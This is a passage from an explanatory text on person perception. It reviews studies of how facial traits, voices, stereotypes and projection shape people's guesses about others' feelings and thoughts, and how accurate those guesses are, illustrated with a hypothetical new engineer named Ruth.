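Lin and colleagues edited faces to test whether the trait impression itself changes the feeling people attribute. From each of the four patterns, they chose one state that the traits predicted well and paired it with a trait. For each trait, they averaged four faces rated high on it and, separately, four rated low, then added part of the difference between the two averages to a new face or subtracted it. This gave two versions of each of 272 new faces, one looking stronger and the other weaker, for example.

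Participants rated the stronger-looking version of a face 0.40 points lower for embarrassment than the weaker-looking version, on the seven-point scale. The other three differences were between 0.10 and 0.13 points. The table gives the American results. Each figure compares the two edited versions, so the difference between either version and the original photograph would presumably be smaller.

| Edit | Feeling and scenario | Change in trait rating | Change in feeling rating | Standardised effect, averaged ratings |
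|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Embarrassed, shirt inside out | +0.83 | −0.40 | −1.73 |
| Whiter | Threatened, news of stigma against own group | +0.13 | −0.13 | −0.71 |
| More feminine | Jealous, best friend admires a new friend | +0.27 | +0.13 | 0.66 |
| More leader-like | Lonely, different from everyone else in a group | +0.06 | −0.10 | −0.42 |

All four differences were statistically significant and in the direction the correlations had suggested. This is good evidence that changing a face changes the feelings people attribute to its owner, but weaker evidence that the particular trait in each row is responsible.

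The edit meant to make faces look more leader-like raised ratings of leader-likeness by only 0.06 points but lowered ratings of loneliness by 0.10. The two scales may not be directly comparable, but a larger change in loneliness would be surprising if people inferred it only from leader-likeness. The edit probably changed something else that viewers noticed, such as apparent age or mood.

The embarrassment result has a similar problem. According to the supplement to *How trait impressions of faces shape subsequent mental state inferences*, femininity was the trait most closely linked to both embarrassment and jealousy. The researchers wanted four different traits, so they paired embarrassment with strength instead. A face that looks stronger often looks more masculine too, and participants may have applied the stereotype that men don't fuss about their clothes.

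### Large effects, small shifts

A standardised effect of −1.73 would normally count as very large, but the rating moved by less than half a point, and most people would hardly notice the difference between a 4.4 and a 4.0. Both figures are correct, because the size of the standardised effect depends on what the researchers divided the change in rating by.

A standardised effect is a difference divided by a measure of scatter. Here, the researchers averaged the ratings of each version of a face, and the scatter was how much the difference between the two versions varied across faces. Dividing the difference of 0.40 points by the standardised effect of 1.73 gives a scatter of about 0.23 points, so most faces shifted by a similar amount.

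Individual ratings vary much more, with a standard deviation between 1.3 and 1.5 points in the pilot study, which used five other states. Averaging fifty ratings reduces the random variation to about 0.2 points. Dividing each shift by a standard deviation of 1.4 gives an effect size of about 0.3 for embarrassment and below 0.1 for the other three shifts.

If the ratings followed a bell curve with that scatter, a randomly drawn embarrassment rating of a stronger-looking face would be lower than one of a weaker-looking face about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the edit had no effect. For the other three edits, the figure would be 52% or 53%. The large standardised effects therefore show that the influence is consistent across faces, but not that a viewer's guess about one person depends much on that person's face.

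Participants also rated both versions of each face, sometimes with only one other picture in between. Some may have noticed the resemblance and exaggerated the difference, which people rarely get the chance to do outside a laboratory. But the edits were mostly slight, and real faces differ in apparent strength or femininity by far more than 0.83 or 0.27 points. A small bias could also matter if many people share it. Lin and colleagues suggest that people may think a woman with an introverted-looking face doesn't want company and avoid her, so that she has fewer conversations and ends up seeming introverted. They didn't test this, but it could easily happen to Ruth.

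### Other parts of the world

The researchers repeated the work in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America. In each region, they first checked which traits and feelings went together, then ran the editing experiment only for those pairs. The effects of looking stronger and looking whiter appeared in all five regions, including the United States.

The other two pairs had exceptions. In the African sample, looking feminine was unrelated to seeming jealous (the correlation was 0.01). In the Asian sample, looking leader-like had no significant relation to seeming lonely. The paper's results section lists the leader-like edit as an exception in South America, but its discussion includes the region among those where the effect held, so the result there is unclear.

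The African and Asian exceptions probably have different causes. African participants' ratings of how feminine the faces looked correlated between 0.95 and 0.99 with those from other regions, so they saw the same femininity but apparently didn't expect feminine people to be more jealous. Asian participants' ratings of how leader-like the faces looked correlated only 0.38 on average with those from other regions. They may have picked out different people as leaders, or they may have had different ideas about how leaders feel. As in the Mind-space account, people can differ both in where they place someone on a trait and in what they infer from it.

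These samples don't represent whole continents. All the participants were fluent in English and took part online, so they had probably seen many of the same films.

### Influence without a right answer

Lin and colleagues describe the participants' judgements as biased by facial appearance, but they measured whether appearance influenced the judgements, not whether it made them less accurate. As with the invented school scenes, the ratings can't be checked against a right answer because, as far as anyone knows, the people in the photographs were never in the scenarios.

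Rating the two versions of the face differently isn't necessarily a mistake. The edited pictures don't show a real person, and participants saw what looked like two slightly different men. If strong-looking people really did embarrass less easily, it would make sense to give the stronger-looking version a lower embarrassment rating. But most of the evidence suggests that faces carry little information of that kind.

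The design also used only one scenario for each state, so the "lonely" result may be about standing out in a group rather than loneliness in general. Participants saw still photographs and read a few words, while someone watching a real person discover that his shirt is inside out could see him blush or laugh.

### Where the impressions come from

Strangers agree to some extent about the character they see in a face, even though faces reveal little about character. Over and Cook (2026), in *Understanding the role of cultural learning in the emergence of first impressions*, argue that people learn these impressions, mostly from their culture. Their account, trait inference mapping, combines face-space with a space of characters much like Mind-space. When a kind of face repeatedly goes with a kind of character, the observer links a region of face-space to a region of the character space. A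 new face near that region of face-space then automatically brings the linked character to mind.

A person's own experience can create such links. Someone who had a kind teacher may expect kindness from people who look like that teacher. But these links differ from person to person, so they can't explain why a whole community shares a false impression. Over and Cook argue that children's books, films, cartoons and propaganda show everyone the same pairings, much more consistently than real life does. Film villains, for example, are disproportionately bald or disfigured. *The cultural learning account of first impressions* (Cook, Eggleston and Over, 2022) gives the example of antisemitic propaganda, which paired certain facial features with greed.

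The rival view is that at least some of the links evolved by natural selection. In the best-known example, people tend to judge adults with round faces and large eyes as weak and naive. Babies have such faces and really are weak and naive, so on this view an inborn response to babies spreads to adults who look like them. Misjudging these adults does little harm compared with neglecting a baby. The psychologist Mark Schaller makes a similar argument about faces that look untrustworthy, comparing the response to a smoke detector, which is more useful if it gives some false alarms than if it misses a fire.

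The argument that false alarms do little harm is stronger for babyish faces than for dishonest-looking ones. A tendency to raise false alarms is useful only if it also makes people more likely to react when the thing they are looking for is there. Round faces do identify babies, but if the shape of an adult's face is almost unrelated to honesty, distrusting certain faces would not help people avoid dishonest adults. Some supporters reply that faces may have been more informative in ancestral times, which is possible but very hard to check.

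Evidence from children hasn't settled whether these impressions are inborn. American children agree with adults about which faces look nice from about the age of three, which some researchers consider too early for much cultural learning. But people also think that people who wear glasses are intelligent, and children pick this up at about the same age. Glasses have existed for less than 800 years, so that belief could not have evolved. Adults show it after seeing a face for a tenth of a second, even when researchers have told them to ignore the glasses. So neither speed nor early appearance proves that an impression is inborn.

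Infants' preferences are harder for Over and Cook to explain, because infants have seen few films. Jessen and Grossmann found that seven-month-old babies looked longer at faces that adults consider trustworthy. Eggleston and colleagues showed the same faces to adults, who thought the trustworthy ones looked happier and the untrustworthy ones angrier, so the babies may simply have preferred a hint of a smile. The mood ratings in Lin and colleagues' study address the same confusion between a face's shape and its apparent expression.

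Comparisons between cultures suggest that people share some first impressions of faces but not others. Zebrowitz and colleagues asked American students and the Tsimane', an isolated people in Bolivia, to judge faces. Both groups thought attractive people were more sociable and more knowledgeable. But the Americans agreed strongly with one another about which White faces looked warm or dominant, while the Tsimane' showed no reliable agreement. Round, babyish faces also had no effect on the Tsimane's judgements, which casts some doubt on the idea of an inborn response to baby-faced adults.

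Scott and colleagues compared twelve societies and found that the more urban ones linked masculine faces with aggression more strongly. Urbanisation accounted for about 90% of the difference between societies. Over and Cook take this as support for the view that people learn the link from films and illustrated books, because city dwellers see more of both. But city dwellers also meet more strangers and have more schooling, and with only twelve societies the data can't separate these explanations.

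Hester and colleagues found that ratings differed little between countries. That result fits both accounts, since either an inborn tendency or worldwide exposure to the same media would produce it.

On balance, the evidence shows that culture can produce quick, automatic and widely shared impressions without help from evolution, though evolution may still contribute. Over and Cook accept that people may be born with a warm response to babyish features, which makes it easier to learn that such faces belong to kind people. They add that people also prefer rounded cars and sofas, so this response can't be a judgement of character. Sutherland and Young suggest that impressions also come from people applying to strangers what they have learned from familiar faces.

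These accounts explain little about the last step, in which people infer a feeling in a particular situation from an apparent trait. The African result on jealousy hints that people learn this step too, but the only evidence is the absence of one correlation.

### Learning a stereotype from three faces

In *Learning Too Much From Too Little*, Bai, Uddenberg and colleagues (2025) ran six experiments with 1,565 participants to test how little evidence people need to form a stereotype. They used computer-generated faces that varied along a dimension roughly like width, chosen because it was unrelated to familiar impressions such as trustworthiness. Each face came with an act of generosity, such as the share of $100 that the person had donated. Across all the faces, appearance and generosity were unrelated, but the researchers picked the first few examples so that, for instance, narrower faces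 always gave more.

In the first experiment, 120 students saw eleven such faces and quickly learned the false pattern. The researchers then offered them 110 more, warning them that decisions based on small samples aren't always accurate. Half of the students had to look at all of the faces, and the rest could stop whenever they liked. Those who could stop did so after seeing an average of 23 of the 121 faces. Their final judgements followed the false pattern more closely than those of students who saw every face.

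In a second experiment, 320 people online learned from five examples that people with narrow faces gave more, or that they gave less, depending on which pattern the researchers had built into the examples. A later experiment with only three examples had similar results. On this account, people learn quite well from the examples they have, but they stop looking too soon to discover that those examples were unusual.

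The experiments made the link between face width and generosity easy to learn. The first examples fitted the pattern perfectly, and in the first experiment they appeared in order from the meanest person to the most generous. In the second experiment, the instructions told participants to figure out whether appearance predicted generosity. In ordinary life, people don't get such instructions, and they don't see others' good and bad deeds in order. The experiments show that people can learn such a link from a handful of cases, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory.

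This work is compatible with cultural learning. A stereotype will be personal if the first few cases come from someone's own acquaintances, but thousands of people will share it if those cases come from a popular film. Children can also learn from how others react. In an experiment by Eggleston and colleagues, children aged five to seven saw unfamiliar faces between smiling or frightened ones. They later had more trust in new people who resembled the faces shown beside smiles.

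### Voices

Ruth's colleagues may first meet her on the phone. Cook and colleagues argue that the same kind of learning could link voices to characters, because an observer can represent a character separately from the sight or sound that brings it to mind. Recent evidence suggests that impressions of voices and faces have a similar structure.

Irvine and Lavan (2026), in *Can conceptual beliefs shape impressions from voices?*, studied 369 people in the United States. One group listened to 80 unfamiliar speakers reading neutral sentences, and each listener rated them on three of ten characteristics, which included friendliness, competence, health and age. The listeners then answered questions about people in general, such as how likely an attractive person is to be healthy.

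For 45 pairs of characteristics, the researchers then compared how strongly people believed the two go together with how strongly they went together in their ratings of the voices. The correlation was 0.63. If people believed that educated people tend to be professional, for instance, voices that sounded educated also tended to sound professional. The correlation was 0.67 for a separate group who rated faces, 0.59 for computer-generated voices, and 0.66 for people with voice disorders.

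So a listener who thinks Ruth sounds educated may also hear her as competent, partly because the listener believes the two traits go together. The study doesn't establish that the belief came first. Both beliefs and impressions might reflect patterns people have met in real life, if educated people do tend to sound professional. The link between beliefs and impressions was also much weaker within individuals than these group figures suggest, and weaker for ordinary voices than for faces.

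Irvine and Lavan asked only about lasting characteristics, not about what the speakers were thinking or feeling. The face experiments suggest that a speaker with a confident voice would also seem less embarrassed about an inside-out shirt. Researchers could test this directly by pairing the same scenarios with recordings of one speaker, edited to sound more or less confident.

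## When people rely on the shortcut and what it saves

The people who judged faces and voices in those experiments had no way to learn more about the strangers, but Ruth's colleagues could ask her what she thought of the meeting, watch her for a few weeks, or spend longer thinking about why a new engineer might keep quiet. Most of them won't do any of these things. A common explanation is that guessing from a trait or a job title takes very little effort and is usually good enough.

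### A satisfactory guess

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people have limited knowledge, time and mental capacity, so they often settle for a satisfactory choice instead of looking for the best one. Researchers call this bounded rationality. *Theory of mind on demand* (Roth and Marsella, 2026) applies the idea to mentalising. Nobody could list everything Ruth might have been thinking. Yet people guess at one another's thoughts all day without noticeable strain, so they presumably consider only a few possibilities.

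According to Roth, an observer without a stereotype would need a separate picture of each person and would have to update it whenever that person did something new. The observer would also have to remember which behaviour points to which state of mind and keep several explanations open at once. A stereotype removes much of this work because one simple picture, already in memory, serves for many people.

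Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose the person chairing Ruth's next meeting wonders whether she would welcome a question. A guess from her job title takes no time and is right 60% of the time. Going over everything Ruth has said that week takes half a minute and is right 75% of the time. (These figures are invented too.) If a right guess is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing, the quick guess is worth 6 points on average and the careful one 7.5. Careful thought is better only if the chair loses less than 1.5 points by taking half a minute's attention away from running the meeting.

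If the chair were trying to work out whether Ruth was about to resign, a right answer might be worth 100 points, and careful thought would be worthwhile if the effort counted for less than 15 points. But if the extra half-minute raised the chance of being right only from 60% to 61%, it would be worth just one point, even for this decision. So a quick guess can be sensible when little depends on the answer, attention is scarce, or further thought wouldn't help much.

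People don't necessarily do this sum. They may have picked up habits that roughly fit it, or habits that don't. The account is also too easy to apply after the fact. If someone thinks carefully about Ruth, we can say the stakes were high, and if he doesn't, we can say they were low. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers need to measure the effort separately, or change how much attention people have and see whether they stereotype more.

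### Four strangers and a talk about Indonesia

The best-known attempt to measure the effort that stereotypes save is *Stereotypes as energy-saving devices* (Macrae, Milne and Bodenhausen, 1994). In its first experiment, students formed impressions of four people from words shown on a screen while listening to a recorded talk about the geography and economy of Indonesia. Some students also saw a label for each person, such as "doctor" or "skinhead". Half of the words about each person fitted the stereotype for that label, such as "aggressive" for the skinhead, and the other half were unrelated to it.

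Afterwards the students tried to recall the words and took a multiple-choice test on Indonesia. Those who had seen the labels remembered an average of 4.4 of the words that fitted the labels, compared with 2.1 for students who had seen no labels. They also answered more test questions correctly, an average of 8.75 compared with 6.66. A label like "skinhead" contains no information about Indonesia, so it presumably helped by making the impressions easier to form, which left the students more attention for the talk.

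In the second experiment, the researchers showed the labels subliminally, too briefly for the students to be aware of them. The saving was the same, which suggests that people can benefit from a stereotype without deciding to use it. The third experiment measured spare attention with a probe reaction task, in which people respond as fast as they can to an occasional signal while busy with something else. People with more attention to spare respond sooner. The labels again produced a saving.

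Henesy (2021), in *Do Stereotypes Simplify Cognitive Processing?*, repeated the first experiment with similar materials, while trying to correct some of its weaknesses, and found that the labels did not improve performance on the second task. This was an undergraduate thesis, and a single failure can have many causes. For instance, the labels couldn't have helped if the new participants didn't share the stereotypes that the labels were supposed to evoke. But the original experiment was small by current standards, and one team ran all three of the successful experiments. It is plausible that stereotypes save mental effort, but the finding is less secure than its fame suggests.

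The design also favoured the labels, because the researchers had picked half of each person's words to match the stereotype. A student who saw "skinhead" could use it to group five words together. Real people don't have traits chosen to fit their jobs. If Ruth is an engineer who sings in a band, coaches a football team and hates spreadsheets, the label "engineer" won't help her colleagues remember much of that.

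### Morning people and evening people

If stereotypes save effort, people should use them more when they have less effort to spare. Bodenhausen (1990), in *Stereotypes as Judgmental Heuristics*, tested this in two studies with people who are most alert in the morning and people who are most alert in the evening. Participants' judgements followed stereotypes much more closely when they were less alert, which was in the evening for morning types and in the morning for evening types.

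In one study, participants judged students accused of misconduct. Some of these students belonged to a group that people associate with the offence, as when an athlete was accused of cheating in an exam. Participants judging at a time of day that didn't suit them were more likely to treat membership in that group as a sign of guilt.

Because the same hour was good for some participants and bad for others, the time of day alone can't explain the difference. If everyone had stereotyped more in the evening, the cause might have been hunger or a long day of lectures. But researchers can choose when people take part, not whether they are morning people, and the two types may differ in other ways. Both studies also appeared in the same paper, so neither independently confirms the other.

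It is also unclear whether the participants lacked the ability to think carefully, the motivation, or both. Bodenhausen suggested that a bad time of day reduces both. A participant who could think carefully but wasn't motivated to might have done better if the case had mattered to her, while one who was too sleepy to follow the evidence would not have.

### Does a label speed up a guess about a thought?

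Macrae's students formed impressions of character and Bodenhausen's participants gave verdicts, but neither group had to say what anyone was thinking. Bodenhausen's participants could have reached their verdicts by associating athletes with cheating, without guessing the accused student's intentions. So these experiments show only that stereotypes may save effort in related tasks, not that they save effort in mentalising.

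Ysidron (2018), in *Stereotype Content*, tested more directly whether stereotypes change the speed of the four inferences that Malle and Holbrook had studied. He varied whether the person being judged belonged to a group stereotyped as warm or cold, and as competent or incompetent. The order of the four inferences stayed largely the same, and neither warmth nor competence significantly affected speed.

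This is also an undergraduate thesis, but it counts against the idea that any stereotype makes any guess about a mind quicker. A stereotype could still speed up some guesses. As Westra's account predicts, a stereotype of coldness might make it easier for an observer to think of a hostile motive and harder to think of a kind one. If participants considered both kinds of motive, the faster and slower responses could cancel out in the average.

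A label might save more or less effort in mentalising than it did in the experiment by Macrae and colleagues. It gives an observer a summary of Ruth's character with almost no effort, but the observer still has to work out what a person like that would think in this meeting, which could make the saving smaller. The saving could also be larger, because the students in the experiment had a list of ten words to use if they had no label, while an observer facing a silent stranger may have nothing but the label.

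### From the category to the individual

Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg proposed in 1990 that an observer can stop at any point between relying fully on a stereotype and doing without one. In their continuum model, people place a stranger in a category almost instantly, usually by an obvious feature such as gender or age. How far they go beyond that category depends on whether the stranger matters to them and whether they have the time and attention to continue.

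Under the model, Ruth's third colleague might hear her job title and think "typical engineer". If he will never work with her, he stops there. Otherwise, he pays attention to what else he can learn, but first tries to fit it to the category because that is easier than starting again. Her dry jokes fit well enough, but then he learns that she spent ten years as an actor. That doesn't fit, so he looks for a better category, such as "engineer who came to it late", or thinks of someone he knows who is like her. If this fails, he finally puts together a picture of Ruth from her separate characteristics, with "engineer" as just one of them. He might also get that far if he were deciding whether to hire her.

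Each step needs more effort than the one before, so the model fits the idea of bounded rationality well. It also explains why motivation doesn't always lead to a fairer judgement. People who need someone's help to reach a shared goal tend to look for individuating information, which is evidence about that particular person. People who feel threatened by someone, or who want to justify their power over that person, tend to look for information that confirms the category. A manager who has passed Ruth over for promotion may put a lot of thought into collecting further examples of how reserved she is.

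Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard challenged the order of the steps in 1996, arguing that people process information about the category and the person at once, with each piece changing the meaning of the others. A blunt remark might seem direct from an engineer and rude from a nurse, and a friendly tone would change how it sounded from either. Defenders of the continuum model reply that the two models differ less than they seem to.

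How much effort the shortcut saves depends on which view is right. If people always think of the category first, taking in information about the individual always requires extra effort, but if they process everything together, a striking detail may take no more effort than a label. A colleague who first meets Ruth while she is laughing loudly on the phone might think of her as cheerful before he thinks of her as an engineer, without making any extra effort to see her as an individual.

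### Projection and the people who seem like us

An observer can also project, guessing what Ruth is thinking from what he would think himself. Like relying on a stereotype, this takes little effort because he doesn't need to find out anything new about her.

Daniel Ames argued in *Inside the Mind Reader's Tool Kit* (2004) that people shift between projecting their own mental states onto others and relying on stereotypes, depending on how similar to themselves the other person seems. He had participants guess the mental states of people whose behaviour was ambiguous. Those who felt generally similar to the person relied more on their own reactions and less on stereotypes of the person's group, while those who felt different did the reverse.

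Suppose a manager interrupts Ruth, an engineer, and Hanna wonders how annoyed Ruth is on a scale from 0 to 10. Hanna would be at 8 herself, but she thinks engineers don't much mind interruptions and would be at about 4. If Ruth seems similar to her, Hanna might give three-quarters of the weight to her own reaction and a quarter to the stereotype, and arrive at 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. If Ruth seems very different, she might reverse the weights and arrive at 5. Hanna's beliefs about engineers and herself are the same in both cases, so the estimates differ only because of how similar Ruth seems to her.

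That sense of similarity can have little basis. Hanna may feel close to Ruth because they come from the same town, though she can't infer from that how Ruth takes interruptions. Stereotypes can also affect how similar people feel. Someone who believes that engineers are unlike other people will feel different from Ruth on hearing her job title, and will then rely on the same stereotype that made her seem different.

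Both strategies matter less when the person's behaviour is clear, as Ruth's friendly invitation in the kitchen was. Ames adds a second low-effort starting point to the continuum model for observers who lack individuating information. A person who doesn't stereotype Ruth isn't necessarily seeing her as an individual, because he may be assuming that she is just like him.

Roth reports an experiment, conducted with Jan Pöppel, that shows how easily people's own knowledge influences such guesses. Sixty people watched a ten-second video of a figure searching a maze for a book and predicted which way it would go after it stopped at a junction. Some never saw where the book was, some saw it briefly at the start, and some saw it throughout. The right answer was that nobody could tell, because the figure didn't know where the book was.

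| What participants saw | Predicted the path towards the book | Predicted the other path | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the book | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Saw it briefly at the start | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Saw it throughout | 16 | 3 | 1 |

Predictions leaned towards the book when participants knew where it was, but with so few people the difference between the three groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Their explanations differed more clearly. Among participants whose explanations Roth could classify, 2 of the 15 who had never seen the book reasoned from their own point of view, compared with 10 of the 16 who had seen it briefly and 13 of the 20 who saw it throughout. One participant wrote, "It was where the book was", as if the figure knew that too.

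Roth's category also included people who said that a direction just felt right or that they always choose from left to right, and these people weren't treating the figure as though it shared their knowledge. Still, only four of the 60 chose "I don't know". The others may have felt that a survey question called for an answer, but people often feel that way about questions in conversation too.

### What a bus driver thinks

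People were just as ready to answer in a study by Roth and Marsella, which asked about much more familiar figures. The researchers recruited 40 people in the United Kingdom through an online platform and asked them about the minds of six people or groups: their mother, their best friend, a bus driver, children in general, the police and the ruling party. For each one, participants gave an example of a belief, a goal, an intention, a habit, a preference and an opinion, and explained why they thought so. The researchers looked for recurring themes in 865 usable responses.

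When participants described people they knew, they could refer to what they had seen. One said their best friend preferred blonde women because all the friend's girlfriends had been blonde. Participants knew only the imaginary bus driver's job, but they still answered questions about him, often in detail. Some wrote that he thought the "public can be rude" because drivers surely see it every day, that he liked to work in the daytime because evening passengers can be difficult, or that he walked a lot to make up for sitting at work. One participant invented a family for him, writing that he would prefer to be at home because "he misses his family".

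These guesses are reasonable. Most bus drivers probably have met rude passengers, and anyone can work that out from the job without any view about what sort of people become bus drivers. In Westra's account, people infer a trait from a group label and then a thought from the trait. Here they infer the thought from the daily routine that goes with the label. Ruth's colleagues could likewise guess that an engineer in her first week is worried about a system she hasn't learned yet, without considering whether engineers are reserved.

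Some answers followed Ames's pattern. One participant said that children want to steal sweets from the fridge, and explained, "I had this goal as a child." Another thought that the ruling party intended to have fun, because its members were elitist and could get away with breaking the rules. The first projected onto children, a group everyone has belonged to, and the second stereotyped politicians, who seemed remote. But the researchers chose these two answers as illustrations, and didn't measure how similar participants felt to anyone.

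Roth and Marsella use the results to support a wider hypothesis, that people form a picture of someone's mind when they need it instead of keeping one ready. Participants probably had no opinion about the preferences of bus drivers until the question appeared, and then put one together from general knowledge about jobs, passengers and families. This would save a lot of effort, because people would never need to think about most of the minds around them.

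Roth and Marsella acknowledge that their study can't confirm this. They didn't record how long people took to answer, so they can't tell whether an answer came from memory or was thought up on the spot. Participants were also asked for an example every time, and someone who would never speculate about a bus driver's habits may do so in a paid survey. Six questions about each of six people or groups should have produced 1,440 examples from 40 participants, but at least two-fifths were missing or unusable. Some of those blanks may have come from people who felt they had no idea.

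### Talking to a person behind the label

If people fall back on a role when they know nothing else, a conversation should change their guesses. Roth studied this with the Human Library, which arranges conversations between members of the public ("readers") and people from stigmatised groups ("human books"). The books' titles included Vitiligo, Pagan, Epilepsy, Dominatrix, Disabled Kid and Bereaved by Suicide. Roth interviewed 11 readers online before and after a session in which each spoke to two books. In the first interview, Roth asked what came to mind when they heard a title and what such a person might think and feel. In the second, Roth asked what had surprised them and whether they would feel differently about another person with the same title.

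Before the session, readers knew only the title, but their guesses were confident and specific. One imagined a dominatrix as angry and aggressive, probably single, and likely to struggle in relationships. Another assumed that people who had had obesity surgery all struggled with food and had some kind of eating disorder. A third guessed that a disabled child would be the centre of her parents' attention and so a little spoiled. This reader started from a situation, as readers did with the bus driver, and inferred a trait from it.

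Some readers instead projected their own feelings. "I feel like that, I would assume everyone would feel like that," one said. Another had once had the same condition as one of the books and, having been self-conscious, expected the book to be too.

After the session, the reader who had expected a spoiled child with protective parents described a girl in her mid-teens whose parents spoke little English. She passed on to them what the doctors had said, and left out the parts that she thought would frighten them. The reader had replaced a general idea of entitlement with an understanding of what this girl wanted, which was to protect her parents. Another reader admitted to having thought that a lonely teenager who researched paganism on his computer might turn violent, but came away thinking that a "normal well-adjusted kid could also be a pagan".

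Many readers said they now saw members of the group as more varied. One reported feeling "more confused than when I went in", because what upset one person might not upset another. After the conversation, that reader had less to say about the group but probably understood better how much its members differ.

But a conversation with one person can also create a new stereotype. A reader who had met an intersex person said of meeting another, "that will be my only reference point". Bai and colleagues' participants formed a general belief from as few as three examples, and this reader had one. Payne and colleagues found that learning about one person doesn't necessarily help with the next. Readers who praise a brave and optimistic disabled girl may expect the next disabled person to be the same, which is a kinder expectation but might be just as wrong.

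The readers had also chosen to attend an event meant to challenge their prejudices, and Roth notes that they were already fairly open. People who avoid such events might react differently. Asking readers for their first associations beforehand and surprises afterwards invited them to describe a change. Roth didn't interview anyone again, so it is unclear how long the new impressions lasted. There was also no comparison group, such as people who read an article about epilepsy instead of talking to someone who has it.

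Roth interprets the interviews to mean that readers start with stereotypes because a detailed picture takes more effort to build, and that they give up the stereotypes only when they have a good enough reason to make that effort. The interviews fit this interpretation, but Roth didn't measure effort, for instance by timing answers or giving readers a second task. The readers mostly described discomfort. One said that not knowing enough about a topic caused real anxiety, because the last thing the reader wanted was to offend anyone. Others spoke of fear of the unfamiliar, or of friends who felt that other ways of living threatened their own.

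Roth counts such feelings as costs too, along with the risk of falling out with one's own group. That may be right, but it makes the account harder to test, since almost any reason for keeping a stereotype can count as a cost. Including these costs also changes what would help. Ruth's colleagues need more time if they rely on her job title because they are busy, but more time won't make much difference if they are afraid of asking a clumsy question. In that case, it might help if she spoke to them first.

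## When the shortcut helps accuracy and when it hurts

Guessing what someone is thinking from a trait or a job title takes little effort, but checking whether the guess is right requires a record of what the person was actually thinking. The studies that used invented school scenes or photographs with scenarios had no such record.

### Scoring a guess against a reported thought

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the usual method for measuring how accurately people infer others' thoughts around 1990. Researchers film a person in conversation. Right afterwards, she watches the film, stops it wherever she remembers having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Later, other people watch the film, which stops at the same points, and write down what they think she was thinking or feeling. Coders compare each guess with what she reported and score how closely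 the content matches. A perceiver's average score is called empathic accuracy, though it has little to do with kindness.

The method scores perceivers on the content of a person's thoughts as well as her mood. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) gives the example of a woman enjoying herself in a bar, who may be glad that a hard day at work is over or pleased that someone is flirting with her. A perceiver who writes only that she feels good misses most of what she was thinking. However, the method relies on the woman's own report, and she may forget a thought or leave out an embarrassing one.

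A perceiver can earn the same score by observing a person or by knowing what people in her position usually think. Suppose Ruth watches a film of the planning meeting and reports that in the tenth minute she was worried about a system she hadn't learned yet. Piet guesses that she was worried about not knowing enough. He may have seen her frown at a diagram, or he may believe that newcomers usually worry about this, in which case he would have written the same thing about any newcomer at any point in the meeting.

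To separate the two, researchers compare a guess with thoughts it wasn't about. If Piet's guess for the tenth minute fits another newcomer's thoughts almost as well as it fits Ruth's, he knows what newcomers usually think. If it fits Ruth's thoughts throughout the meeting better than other people's, he knows something about Ruth. He knows what she was thinking at that moment only if the guess fits her thought in the tenth minute better than her other thoughts.

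Psychologists call success in judging the typical person "stereotype accuracy", a confusing term because it doesn't mean that stereotypes in general are accurate. Biesanz and colleagues found that as people get to know someone, this kind of accuracy declines in their judgements of personality, while their accuracy about that particular person improves.

### Fourteen new mothers

Lewis, Hodges and colleagues (2012), in *Reading Between the Minds*, used this method to study stereotypes. Each of 161 students watched films of about 12 women, from a set of 14, talking about the recent birth of their first child. The students guessed the first four thoughts that each woman had reported. Other people rated how typical of a new mother each thought and guess was. They considered it very typical to think about how exhausting a newborn is, and much less typical to feel sad that one's old self had disappeared.

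The students averaged 24.2 out of 100. When the researchers paired guesses with other thoughts of the same mother, the average was 20.3, and when they paired guesses with a different mother's thoughts, it was 16.5. So about two-thirds of the students' score came from guesses that would have suited any of these women. Knowing which mother they were watching added roughly four points, and knowing what she was thinking at that moment added another four.

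Those last two figures are imprecise. Each comparison used only 192 mismatched pairs, and the difference between 20.3 and 16.5 was not statistically significant. Beliefs about mothers may also not account for all of the 16.5 points. All the women were talking about the same event, so a student with no views about mothers could still guess that a woman discussing her baby was thinking about her baby.

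Typical guesses were more accurate than untypical ones, especially when the mother's thought was typical. The table shows the scores that the researchers' statistical model predicts, where "typical" means one standard deviation above average typicality and "untypical" means one standard deviation below.

| Guess | Untypical thought | Average thought | Typical thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untypical | 20.9 | 19.5 | 18.1 |
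| Average | 22.8 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| Typical | 24.8 | 29.7 | 34.5 |

When a thought was typical, typical guesses scored almost twice as high as untypical ones. Surprisingly, typical guesses also scored slightly higher when the thought was untypical. One reason may be that the "untypical" thoughts were only less typical than most of the 56 thoughts and did not necessarily contradict the stereotype. In the model, typical guesses lose their advantage when a thought is about 0.9 points below average on the four-point typicality scale. A mother's regret about having a child would probably fall well below that, and a student who relied on the stereotype would misread her.

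It is less certain that stereotypes produced the typical guesses. A student who heard a mother complain about her broken nights and wrote "she is tired" made a typical guess, but based it on the mother's words. Lewis and colleagues tried to allow for this by having other people watch the films and rate how easy each thought was to infer, and the pattern remained after they accounted for these ratings. But the ratings measure how easy a thought was to infer in general, so they can't show how any one student arrived at a guess.

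About 19% of the variation in how accurately students guessed the mothers' thoughts came from differences between thoughts, and 7% came from differences between students. Almost none came from differences between mothers, so no mother was consistently easy to read. Most of the rest was unexplained. If the same holds at Ruth's company, it matters more whether Ruth is thinking what people in her position usually think than which colleague is guessing or how hard she is to read.

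### Nine men from the Middle East

People mostly think well of new mothers, and much of what they believe about them is true. Lewis and colleagues expected an inaccurate stereotype to make people worse at guessing what others are thinking. Hodges and Kezer set out to test this with a group that American media often portray as violent and hostile to women.

Hodges and Kezer filmed nine men who had grown up in the Middle East and were studying in the United States. An interviewer asked the men to describe themselves and their home country, and to compare women's roles in the two societies. A separate group of 60 students wrote down what a stereotypical Middle Eastern man would think in response to each question, and the researchers drew about 60 themes from their answers. Then 326 White American students watched some of the films and guessed the men's thoughts. The researchers had publicly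 recorded their prediction that guesses matching the themes would be less accurate.

The guesses that matched the themes were more accurate, but the advantage was small. The students did poorly overall, averaging 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

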